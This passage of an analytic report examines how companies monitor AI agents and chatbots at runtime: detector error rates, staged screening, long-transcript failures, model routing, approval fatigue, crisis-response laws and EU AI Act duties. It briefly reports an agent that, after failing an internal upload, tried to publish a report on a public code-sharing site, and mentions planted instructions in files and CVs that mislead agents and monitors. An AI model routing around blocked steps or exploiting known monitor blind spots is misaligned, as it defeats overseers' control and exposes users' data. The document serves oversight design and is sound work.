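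An outside test was much less favourable. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary on besthub.dev, reports that when researchers gave the agent deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Even among those that should have reached the classifier, it missed 70%. A summary is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because vague instructions cause the same confusion about permission that Anthropic describes.

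Auto mode would do little to prevent the ranking in the office session. If the spreadsheet were in the project folder, the ranking would be a file edit and would need no check. Even if the classifier examined it, the agent would be acting with permission, because the manager had asked for the ranking. A supermarket would need to check instead whether the use is on its own list of prohibited uses.

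### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. The real share of sessions that move into a higher risk category is unknown, so the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose an agent runs one million sessions and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, move into a higher risk tier. A detector that catches 90% of these raises 4,500 true alarms. If it also flags 1% of the other 995,000 sessions, it raises 9,950 false alarms, so only about 31% of its alarms are correct.

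| Sessions that cross | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |

In this example, reducing false positives matters far more than catching the last few crossings. At a 1% false-positive rate, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms only from 31% to 33%. With the probe's published catch rate of 43% at the same false-positive rate, the share would be 18%.

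The problem gets worse if the software checks every step. Gao gives the formula for a harmless session with n steps, each with false-alarm rate p:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a harmless session of 200 independent steps has about an 18% chance of setting off at least one alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). About 180,000 of the 995,000 harmless sessions would then set off an alarm, and only 2.4% of all alarms would be right. Steps in a real session aren't independent, since a detector that misreads a file once may misread it again. The share of harmless sessions with a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same few sessions, to 20%, if no session has more than one.

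Auto mode's 0.4% is also a rate per action. On the same assumption of independence, a harmless session with 100 such actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way to continue, so most wrong blocks lead to a single retry. The same rate would be unworkable if every alarm went to a human reviewer.

A company also needs enough harmless sessions to set its threshold. Gao calculates that at least 59 independent sessions are needed to be 95% confident of a false-alarm rate below 5%. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299 sessions and a 0.1% limit requires nearly 3,000. These are minimums, and they assume that future sessions resemble the ones in the sample.

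### Screening in two stages

A detector that uses little compute can examine every session and pass only the suspicious ones to a detector that uses more. Suppose 5,000 of a million sessions cross into a higher risk category, and the first stage catches 95% of these crossings and flags 5% of the harmless sessions. It then passes on about 54,500 sessions, or one in eighteen. If the second stage confirms 95% of the real crossings it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless sessions, the two stages together catch about 90% of crossings with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and about 82% of alarms are correct.

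The arithmetic assumes that the second stage can tell apart cases that the first stage could not. In auto mode it mostly can, since it cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged. But it also cleared some dangerous ones, which raised the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage can't correct the first stage's misses, because actions that the first stage passes as harmless never reach it.

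Kramár and colleagues avoid some of this by accepting the probe's score when it is very low or very high and using the language model only when the probe is unsure. This combination made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in errors is within the range of uncertainty.

For an office agent, the first stage could be a rule that flags any file containing people's names alongside an instruction to compare, choose or remove. The second could be a language model that reads the manager's instructions and the proposed edit together.

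### Tests on whole conversations

Most tests of detectors still use single messages, but several from 2026 use complete conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage system on 662 simulated conversations with people seeking mental health support. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company. Five psychologists labeled each turn as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others.

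The system flagged 92% of the conversations that contained a risk and correctly passed 85% of the safe ones. Its performance didn't fall in longer conversations, though these averaged only about 14 turns. Three-quarters of the conversations contained a risk, far more than in ordinary chatbot use. If one conversation in 1,000 were risky, only about one in 160 alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be correct.

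Transcript length matters more for agents. *Classifier context rot* reports that leading models acting as judges missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after a very long stretch of harmless activity. They were worst at finding dangerous actions in the middle of the transcript. Checking more often helped, because each check then came soon after the latest actions.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that when conversations grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven models lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved. Auto mode's block rate also stayed flat as sessions got longer, possibly because its classifier receives a shortened record. Results on short sessions did not predict which of the seven models would lose accuracy, so a company has to test its own monitor on sessions as long as its real ones.

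Checking a growing history frequently takes a lot of computation. If a judge rereads everything at each of 200 steps of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 steps' worth of text, about 100 times as much as if it read each step once. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* scored each exchange separately partly for this reason, and acknowledges that such scores can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones. Keeping a running state of the session avoids most of the rereading.

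Repeated detections are stronger evidence than a single detection. In chatbot replies, Akpinar and colleagues found that a worrying behaviour detected in one turn was more likely than usual to appear in the next. They treat a single detection as insufficient evidence of psychological harm. A monitor could therefore wait for a second sign before raising an alarm, but waiting may be dangerous if the first sign is a message about wanting to die.

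### Raising the alarm before the irreversible step

An alarm about the ranking can come a little late and still be useful, but once the rejection emails have gone out, the company can only apologise. How late the alarm can come depends on the number of steps between the first sign of trouble and the first action that can't be undone. In the office session, the agent proposes the emails immediately after writing the ranking, so the monitor has until that proposal to raise the alarm.

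The delay between a change and its detection is as important as accuracy. Mishra and colleagues include time to detection among their measures for whole sessions. In Areias and colleagues' study, the system and the psychologists first flagged a risk at the same turn in the median conversation, but the average difference was 1.9 turns. Even with an average like this, the warning may have come much too late in a few conversations.

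Some researchers try to predict violations. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has opened, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. The monitor uses earlier runs to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. It caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and flagged 11.8% of harmless runs.

Those figures don't show that watching the agent's steps added anything, because the monitor is also given the type of task. Every communication task in the experiment ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling tasks, compared with 3–4% of debugging and system-administration tasks. By the paper's counts, flagging every communication and data-handling task at the start would have caught 97% of all violations, with false alarms on 12% of harmless runs. The experiment was also small, with 72 test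 runs.

*DreamGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of cases on the SafetyDrift benchmark. This figure means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that intervened at step one in every case would score 100%.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict whether an agent would fail at its task. Failure is different from high stakes, but detecting either raises the question of how early a monitor can give warning. With thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Predicting further ahead gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures on some benchmarks. Two older methods also caught most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but their alerts tended to come just before the run ended.

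Prediction is unnecessary for actions that a company can list in advance. For example, the software can hold every email to an outsider until a slower check finishes. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's test, the language-model judge took about 0.6 seconds per step, so checking 200 steps would add two minutes to a session, while checking only the emails would add about a second. A nightly review of logs can still show how often the detector fails, but it comes too late to prevent harm in that day's sessions.

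In a conversation, the software should hold the chatbot's reply until it has finished checking the student's message, since the student may act on the reply.

### Context that the monitor doesn't have

Sometimes the deciding fact isn't in the session. In *The Oversight Gap*, monitors that received a single transcript stayed at about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, when the answer depended on information from elsewhere. Longer transcripts didn't help, and a better model wouldn't have either, because the evidence was missing. When the monitors received a pair of records and the rule for judging them, accuracy rose to 86% in sessions of 16 turns.

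The office agent might work on a sheet called "list_final" with columns headed A, B and C. The tool calls would not show that each row describes a job applicant. If the company labels the file when somebody creates it, the monitor can read the label. Anthropic did something similar when it told auto mode's classifier whether a code repository was public and whether a user had unsaved work.

More context also brings risks. If the monitor reads the CVs, hidden text in one of them could mislead it as well as the agent. The safest additions are short facts, such as a file's type and owner or an email's recipient, taken from systems that outsiders can't edit.

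### Languages and contested labels

A monitor that works in English may fail in Finnish. McKenzie and colleagues' training messages were in English, French, German and Hindi, and the language made no significant difference to the probe's accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote all of those messages, and a European supermarket's staff and customers also speak languages other than those four.

Translation alone would not make a test adequate, since the meaning of a remark can depend on local habits. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) includes 100 four-turn conversations, written for a Chinese setting, in which the last request can't be judged safely without the earlier turns. For example, a pronoun may refer to something dangerous mentioned earlier, or pressure from another person may build over several messages. A detector that reads only the latest message would fail such a test,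 however well it handled Chinese.

A company can have local speakers label a few dozen real examples in each language, then use some to adjust the detector and others to measure its errors. For languages where the detector is weak, the company can also rely more on rules about tools, because the software can recognise an outgoing email in any language.

People also disagree about which sessions are high-stakes. When McKenzie and colleagues checked 20 examples from each test dataset, pairs of human reviewers agreed 78% of the time. Each reviewer agreed with GPT-4o's labels more often (87%), which gives some support to using them. On one dataset of attempts to obtain harmful answers, where cultural knowledge mattered, the reviewers agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Actual disagreement is probably higher, because the researchers had already removed the examples that GPT-4o labeled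 ambiguous.

Experts have similar trouble with timing. The psychologists in Areias and colleagues' study mostly agreed on which conversations contained a risk, but agreed less on where it began. When they disagreed, their starting points were almost two turns apart on average. The researchers counted a turn as risky if any psychologist had flagged it, which is cautious but treats one person's suspicion as fact.

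Narrower questions reduce disagreement among reviewers. They may argue about whether sorting applicants by distance from the shop is "high-stakes", but they are more likely to agree that it "filters named people". A company should have at least two people label each test session, and it should report the detector's results separately for the sessions on which they disagreed. If reviewers disagree about one session in five, an accuracy of 99% mostly measures how closely the detector matches one set of labels.

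### The privacy cost of reading every session

To detect rare cases, software has to examine all the ordinary ones, including managers' instructions, applicants' CVs and students' private messages. Staff may reasonably worry that their employer will use the same logs to judge their work. A student who knows that software reviews every message to a homework chatbot may not mention suicide at all, and the software would then miss a case it was meant to detect.

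A probe that estimates whether somebody is suicidal produces very private information, even though its output is only a number and it seems less intrusive than a person reading the conversation. A company could misuse that number without keeping any of the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation and surveillance easier.

A company can limit the intrusion by running the check during the session, discarding low scores immediately and letting people read only the sessions that set off an alarm. It can also limit who sees the alarms, ban their use for appraising staff, and tell users in advance what the software looks for. If the law or company policy requires it to keep records for longer, it can store them separately from the scores. Anthropic restricted its study of real auto mode sessions to accounts that had opted in to this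 use of their data. That works for research but not for a live safety check, because the student most at risk might not have opted in.

Fewer false alarms also mean less intrusion. In the illustrative example, reviewers would open 9,950 harmless sessions at a 1% false-positive rate and 995 at a 0.1% rate. A tool rule would catch the emails without any conversation being read, so a company should use one wherever the harm depends on an action it can specify. The homework session has no such action, so the company can notice the student's message only by reading it.

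## Responding when the stakes rise

An alarm during a session protects people only if the company has already decided how to respond. The software could do anything from asking the manager a question to shutting the agent down. A response that works in the office session might be dangerous in the homework session, so each kind of use needs its own plan.

### Seven responses

| Response | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
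|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | Clears up a vague instruction in seconds | The user says yes without thinking | Almost everyone gives the same answer |
| Add information | Leaves the user free to continue | The user stops reading a familiar notice | Users carry on exactly as before |
| Switch to another model | The session continues with a more careful or less dangerous model | Harmless requests get worse answers | Users rephrase, switch back or complain |
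| Withdraw tools | Blocks an action whatever the agent intends | The agent or user finds another route | Attempts at the same result with other tools |
| Require approval | Adds a person's judgement before the action | The approver clicks through | Approval rates near 100%, given within seconds |
| Hand over to a person | A person can use facts from outside the session | Nobody is free, or the person lacks the history | Long waits, users who leave before anyone answers |
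| Stop | Prevents every later step | Work stays half-finished, or a person in distress is left alone | Inconsistent files, users who restart elsewhere |

The order reflects how much each response interrupts the session, not how much it protects people. The last response is probably the worst for the student.

### Questions and warnings

A question works best when an instruction has several plausible meanings. If the manager writes "deal with the applications", the agent can ask whether that means filing them or choosing between them. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent can ask the user for the go-ahead. As a stronger response, the software returns to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic.

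Asking achieves little if the manager replies "yes, rank them". The agent then needs to decline, explain that the company doesn't allow this use, and preferably name someone in HR who can help.

A warning can also go to the agent instead of the user. In auto mode, a probe screens web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 720 attacks of this kind against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were very few successful attacks for the warnings to prevent.

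### Switching to a more careful model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could switch models during a ChatGPT conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the router worked message by message, that switches were temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for acute distress, then extended it to sensitive or emotional topics in general.

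The router originally sent such messages to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By October 2025, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, OpenAI was sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant because it answered faster. OpenAI has since replaced these models.

Routing lets a company use its most careful model where it matters without making every algebra question slower. But the student may notice a change of tone just after saying something very private. A broad trigger also reroutes people who are merely sad, and users can't easily report a bad switch if they don't know it happened.

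If the system switches models one message at a time, the default model answers again when the student returns to quadratic equations. That model therefore also needs the saved note about the earlier message.

### Switching to a less capable model

For cybersecurity, the company switches models for the opposite reason, to give the user less capable help. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding software sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, and notified the user.

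OpenAI later changed this, and for certain GPT-5.6 models it runs an extra check while the user waits. The user can retry with a faster, weaker model instead of waiting, but the software doesn't switch models without telling the user. If the check finds the answer unsafe to provide, the user sees only that the content can't be shown.

Anthropic still switches models automatically when its classifiers flag a request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. A notice announces the switch, and a label identifies the model that answered. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

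When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguard for requests about developing advanced AI models switched users to a weaker model without telling them. After researchers complained, the company announced in June 2026 that it would show these switches too (Fortune, 2026). Hiding the switch makes the safeguard harder to probe, but an honest user may unknowingly rely on a weaker model's answer.

False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. OpenAI points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone fixing the code or someone attacking it. Vaughan lists complaints from Codex users, one of whom called the app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. These complaints don't measure the error rate, but both companies have set up programmes that place fewer restrictions on approved security professionals.

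Switching to a less capable model would be pointless in the office session, because that model would still rank the applicants, probably less accurately. Switching suits cases where the danger comes from what the model can do, whereas the danger in hiring comes from what the company does with the answer.

### Withdrawing tools

An agent that loses its email tool may look for another way to finish the task. Anthropic describes an incident inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

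An agent that can write and run code may be able to build a replacement for a missing tool. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a helper function that sends email directly. The supermarket should therefore remove the agent's email tool and also block outgoing email at the network.

Anthropic describes isolating an agent's tools in a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. That work may be worthwhile for an agent that does routine office work and whose tools rarely change.

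### How often people approve

Coding agents provide the best data on approval prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

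Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, but that wouldn't explain why they became less careful as the session went on.

Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

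In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which skips most of these prompts, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps on those plans. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

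Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Part of the reason they reject plans more often than single commands is probably taste, since a programmer can dislike a safe plan. But a plan is also easier to judge, because a single command often makes sense only to someone who remembers the commands before it.

### Approval needs a policy around it

Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is a step that a policy can include, not a way of governing agents in its own right. The policy has to specify when to ask for approval, what to show the approver, and what a "yes" permits. They expect approval without such a policy to fail in three ways, all of which could occur at the supermarket.

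The first is volume. The supermarket's approval entry requires a person to approve every email to an outsider. If the chain's agents send 5,000 of these a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes about 42 hours of work a day, and staff would soon approve emails without really checking them.

Approval can also come too late, as it would for the forty rejections, because the ranking comes first.

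Finally, a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to the approval request. An approver who sees only a polite standard letter has no reason to object, because the letter doesn't show the marks given in earlier steps for a missing driving licence and a long commute.

The argument is sound, though a rule such as "ask before every outside email" is already a policy in the paper's own terms, but a crude one because it ignores the execution path. A better rule would require approval only when an email tells a person about a decision. If that applied to one email in a hundred, the chain would have 50 requests a day, which would take about four hours to review at five minutes each. The approver would see every earlier instruction in the session, and a "yes" would cover only that email's recipients and text.

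The policy also has to cover cases where no approver is available. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to pause ambiguous actions for a person to approve, and to "fail closed" (block the action) when review is unavailable. Blocking is right for rejection emails, which can wait until Monday, but it would be wrong for a reply to the student.

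### Stopping halfway

Stopping is safest before a task begins, but many alarms come after it has started. Suppose the agent has already sent 23 of the 40 rejections. If it stops, the applicants will be treated unequally for a while, but the other 17 could still be considered properly, and HR can then contact the 23.

In other tasks, stopping partway is worse than finishing or never starting. If the agent is moving payroll records from one file to another, stopping in the middle could leave some staff in both files and others in neither. Databases prevent this by grouping changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. An agent's software can similarly save the files before each group of edits. After an alarm, it can then either finish the group or restore the saved version, but it should never finish a group that contains an irreversible step.

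A supplier may also stop the agent without asking the company that deployed it. Under its cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to certain models in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses them. Some customers may receive an error while the model is still producing its answer. A company whose agent depends on such a service should test what happens to its files when access is cut off mid-task.

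In a conversation about suicide, the chatbot should refuse to describe methods but keep talking. Handing the conversation over to a trained person would be better, but most people who use a chatbot at home have no such person available. Giving them a hotline number isn't a handover, because they still have to make the call.

### Laws that require a response to a crisis

Some US states already require chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect and address these expressions, including a referral.

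China regulates similar services through interim measures that five government agencies issued in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to public services that simulate human personality and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction, according to Jiang's *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). The final measures are narrower than the December 2025 draft because they exclude customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*.

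| Law | In force since | What it covers | Is a general chatbot covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Systems capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Probably, if it remembers users and talks like a person |
| New York | November 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining personal dialogue | Doubtful, since it must do all three |
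| China | July 2026 | Public services offering sustained, human-like emotional interaction | Only if it offers that kind of interaction |

California's definition depends on what a system can do, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* warns that it could include tutoring systems and general-purpose chatbots. The exemption for productivity tools doesn't apply to the homework chatbot, because it covers only bots with no other use. New York's exemption is easier to meet, because it covers systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A chatbot that regularly asks students how they are feeling comes closer to New York's definition than one that ignores the subject.

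Both states' laws exclude business productivity tools. If the manager told the office agent that they didn't want to be alive, neither law would require the agent to respond, although the danger would be the same.

Enforcement differs as well. In California, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

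Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared twelve state laws in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* and found that all of them require crisis detection and referral. Nine take effect in 2027. Five, including Colorado's, cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as business use. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when signs of crisis are repeated or severe, so a chatbot there can't just repeat the same hotline number.

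California and New York have since added rules for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a California law signed in September 2026 will require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. New York's new law bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s from 1 January 2027, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Brinsa (2026) argues in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the New York law can apply to general-purpose assistants and that operators must treat every user as a child until they know otherwise.

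### Whether the responses help, and what false alarms cost

The evidence that these responses help people in distress is weak. OpenAI describes its routing as beneficial and says mental health experts guided it, but the company's published tests grade the chatbot's replies, not what happened to users afterwards. From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but a high count would not mean that people used the referrals.

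A company could learn more by randomly giving users one of two forms of help, such as a hotline number or an offer to start a chat with the hotline, and counting how many people in each group make contact. Every user would still get help.

Without outcome data, a company has to weigh false alarms by judgement. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, B the harm that a response prevents in a real case, and C the harm it does in a false one. Responding is worthwhile when

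p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a hotline notice does 100 times as much good in a real crisis as it does harm to someone writing an essay about suicide in novels. The notice is then worthwhile if more than about 1% of alarms are right. Telling a parent can do far more damage when the alarm is false, or when the parent is part of the problem. If the benefit of telling a parent is only ten times the harm, the threshold is about 9%. If only 4% of the detector's alarms are right, as can happen when the event is rare, the company should show the notice but not contact the parent.

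The ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, but the calculation still gives a reason to use mild responses early and require better evidence for strong ones. It leaves out the effect of repetition. A student who has seen the same notice beside twenty essays may not read it when it matters, much as Claude Code's testers stopped reading prompts.

### When a session may return to a lower tier

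Companies have chosen very different rules for ending a heightened response.

| System | What ends the response |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's 2025 router | A new message that doesn't trigger it |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | The user selects the stronger model again |
| OpenAI's extra checks on an account | Recent activity no longer looks risky and a temporary period ends |
| OpenAI's limits on API access | Seven days, or a successful appeal |

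Each rule has a drawback. The router resets too quickly for a crisis. Claude's rule gives the user control, but the original request stays in the conversation and may trigger another switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* therefore suggests editing the message before retrying. While an account is under extra checks, OpenAI may apply them to every request sent to the affected models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

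An agent's move to another task is poor evidence that the danger has passed. The office agent can safely go back to correcting dates, but the ranking is still in the spreadsheet, and the manager could email it tomorrow. The restriction should stay with the file until HR deletes the ranking or takes it over. The forty applicants also keep any rights they gained when the agent evaluated them, whatever the agent does next.

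For the student, the software should make it harder to lower the level than to raise it. It might raise the level as soon as a message scores above 0.6, but lower it only after twenty messages in a row score below 0.3. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching on and off every few seconds. With a single threshold, one cheerful message could lower the level. The student shouldn't have a button to lower it, since someone in danger might press it. But the note should expire, because a bad night at 16 shouldn't affect a person's conversations for years.

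### Response tables for the two sessions

For the office session, the supermarket's rules might look like this.

| Moment | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for corrected dates | Save the old version and continue | Nothing to end |
| The manager writes "deal with the applications" | Ask whether to file them or schedule interviews | A clear, permitted answer |
| The manager asks for a ranking | Decline, explain the ban and offer to contact HR | HR takes over the selection |
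| The agent has already ranked or filtered people | Lock the sheet, withdraw email and alert HR and the agent's owner | HR deletes the ranking or reviews the applications independently |
| The agent proposes the rejections | Hold all forty and show HR the whole session | HR makes its own decision on each applicant |
| Some rejections have gone out | Stop the rest and list the recipients | HR has contacted them and reviewed the approval |

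The chatbot's provider needs a different table for the homework session, with no row in which the conversation stops.

| Moment | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic equations | Help as usual | Nothing to end |
| "I haven't slept for days" | Ask how the student is, and save a short note | The note expires |
| The student writes about not wanting to be alive | Hold the reply for a check, use the most careful model, ask about immediate danger and give a crisis line | A long run of low scores, never a single change of subject |
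| The student mentions a plan or immediate danger | Urge the student to call emergency services, bring in a trained person if there is one, and alert a parent where the law requires it | A person confirms that the student is safe |
| The student returns to algebra | Help with the algebra, keep the raised level and check in again later | The same long run of low scores |
| The student asks for a letter to a younger brother | Ask what the letter is for before writing anything, and treat a goodbye as immediate danger | The student's answer, read together with the earlier messages |

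## Whether duties should attach to uses, models, companies or actions

The supermarket wrote its response table voluntarily. If the office agent's supplier has properly excluded hiring, the EU AI Act doesn't require the supermarket to hold the forty rejections. Nor does it require the homework chatbot's provider to check a reply to a student in crisis. A law that imposed such duties would have to specify what triggers them, and there are five main candidates.

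| Trigger | Effect for the forty applicants | Effect for the student |
|---|---|---|
| A listed use | Protection if hiring is part of the agent's intended purpose | None, because no listed use fits |
| A very capable model | Little, since one unfair ranking isn't a large-scale risk | Some, if the developer trains the model to respond better |
| A large developer | Little, since the supplier and the supermarket are probably too small | Some, if the developer must show how it handles crises |
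| An action or event | Protection when the agent filters people or sends the emails | Protection when the student expresses suicidal thoughts |
| Harm that has occurred | Compensation, if the applicants find out | Compensation after an injury or death |

Few people want only one of these. They disagree mostly about which should carry the most weight.

### Keeping the list of uses and updating it

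Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues against rules that depend on computing power, because small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large ones. For example, a job applicant who is ranked too low loses the same job whatever the size of the model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) also favours starting from the use, but recommends that rules cover the whole chain of risk around it, not just the AI system. Use-based rules also let a company know its duties before it sells anything, if it can look up its use on a list.

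Defenders of the list can also point out that Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add a use without new legislation if the use falls within one of Annex III's eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The broad reading of "intended purpose" in the Commission's draft guidelines extends the list's reach further.

The first test of the updating procedure was the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May. The Commission considered 547 consultation responses, about a fifth of which proposed additions to Annex III, and 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The newest incident was almost a year old when the report was published. The Commission proposed no change to the annex. It accepted that most therapy chatbots fit none of the listed uses, but wanted to see how the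 existing rules worked before adding to the list.

The student would probably have to wait longer. The Commission can't use Article 7 to add a use outside the eight areas, and *Article 112* doesn't require it to report on the need for new areas until August 2028. Legislators can move faster. The May review also identified a gap in the rules on AI-generated intimate images, and by July Parliament and the Council, who were already amending the Act, had banned the systems concerned.

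Another objection is that use-based rules cost too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs. They think a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post. That problem came partly from the bill's very broad definition of a decision, and Colorado's law avoids some of it by excluding AI output that is only a trivial factor in a decision.

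### Whether an agent has a purpose that anyone can assess

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act as "artifact-centric" because it regulates models and systems as separate technical objects, as if somebody could identify the risks of each and assign them to one company. An agent's risks also depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. If the supermarket connects the office agent to its personnel files, the agent can do more harm, but the legal duties may stay the same. The companies that make an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories.

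This criticism applies to model-based duties as well as use categories. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to pay more attention to the environments in which agents work, and to use the law that already governs them, such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief from the University of Pavia, argues more radically that general agents meet none of the conditions for assessing a product's risks: a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity someone can estimate. A purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to identify particular risks, while a purpose precise enough to assess "would mischaracterise the system", because people buy a general agent to do whatever they need. The agent can also combine actions in ways nobody anticipated, and change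 the chance of harm by learning and by acting on its surroundings. In Faroldi's view, better testing can't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the agent's generality.

The argument is convincing against an agent sold for "any office task". It is weaker against one sold for any office task except evaluating people, if the software actually refuses to evaluate them. The description with the exception is accurate and precise enough for a provider to test whether the refusals work. It still doesn't give the provider a complete list of the remaining risks, so Faroldi is right that an assessment before sale will miss some.

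Faroldi accepts that agents confined to a narrow setting can still have their risks measured. One option is to add up the chance of breaking each rule, weighted by how serious the breach would be:

risk = Σ w·p

Suppose the supermarket assigns a weight of 10 to ranking a named person and 5 to sending an unapproved outside email. If the chances of these breaches in a session are 2% and 1%, the risk is 10 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25. Like the scores in the path framework, this figure is only as accurate as the probabilities behind it. A recruitment agency's staff would ask for rankings far more often, so the supermarket's figure would be useless there.

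Faroldi suggests addressing obligations to general agents themselves, as the law does with people, and designing the agents to treat those obligations as reasons for acting. But Faroldi also thinks observation can't reliably distinguish an agent that accepts a rule from one that merely complies. A regulator would therefore struggle to check whether the design had worked.

Neither criticism requires abandoning the AI Act. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls for technical standards that explicitly cover agents and for guidance from the AI Office. Faroldi recommends that the Office first commission a study of whether the Act's risk-management duties can work for agents already on the market.

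### Duties for the model

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies to models, not systems, but several parts concern agents.

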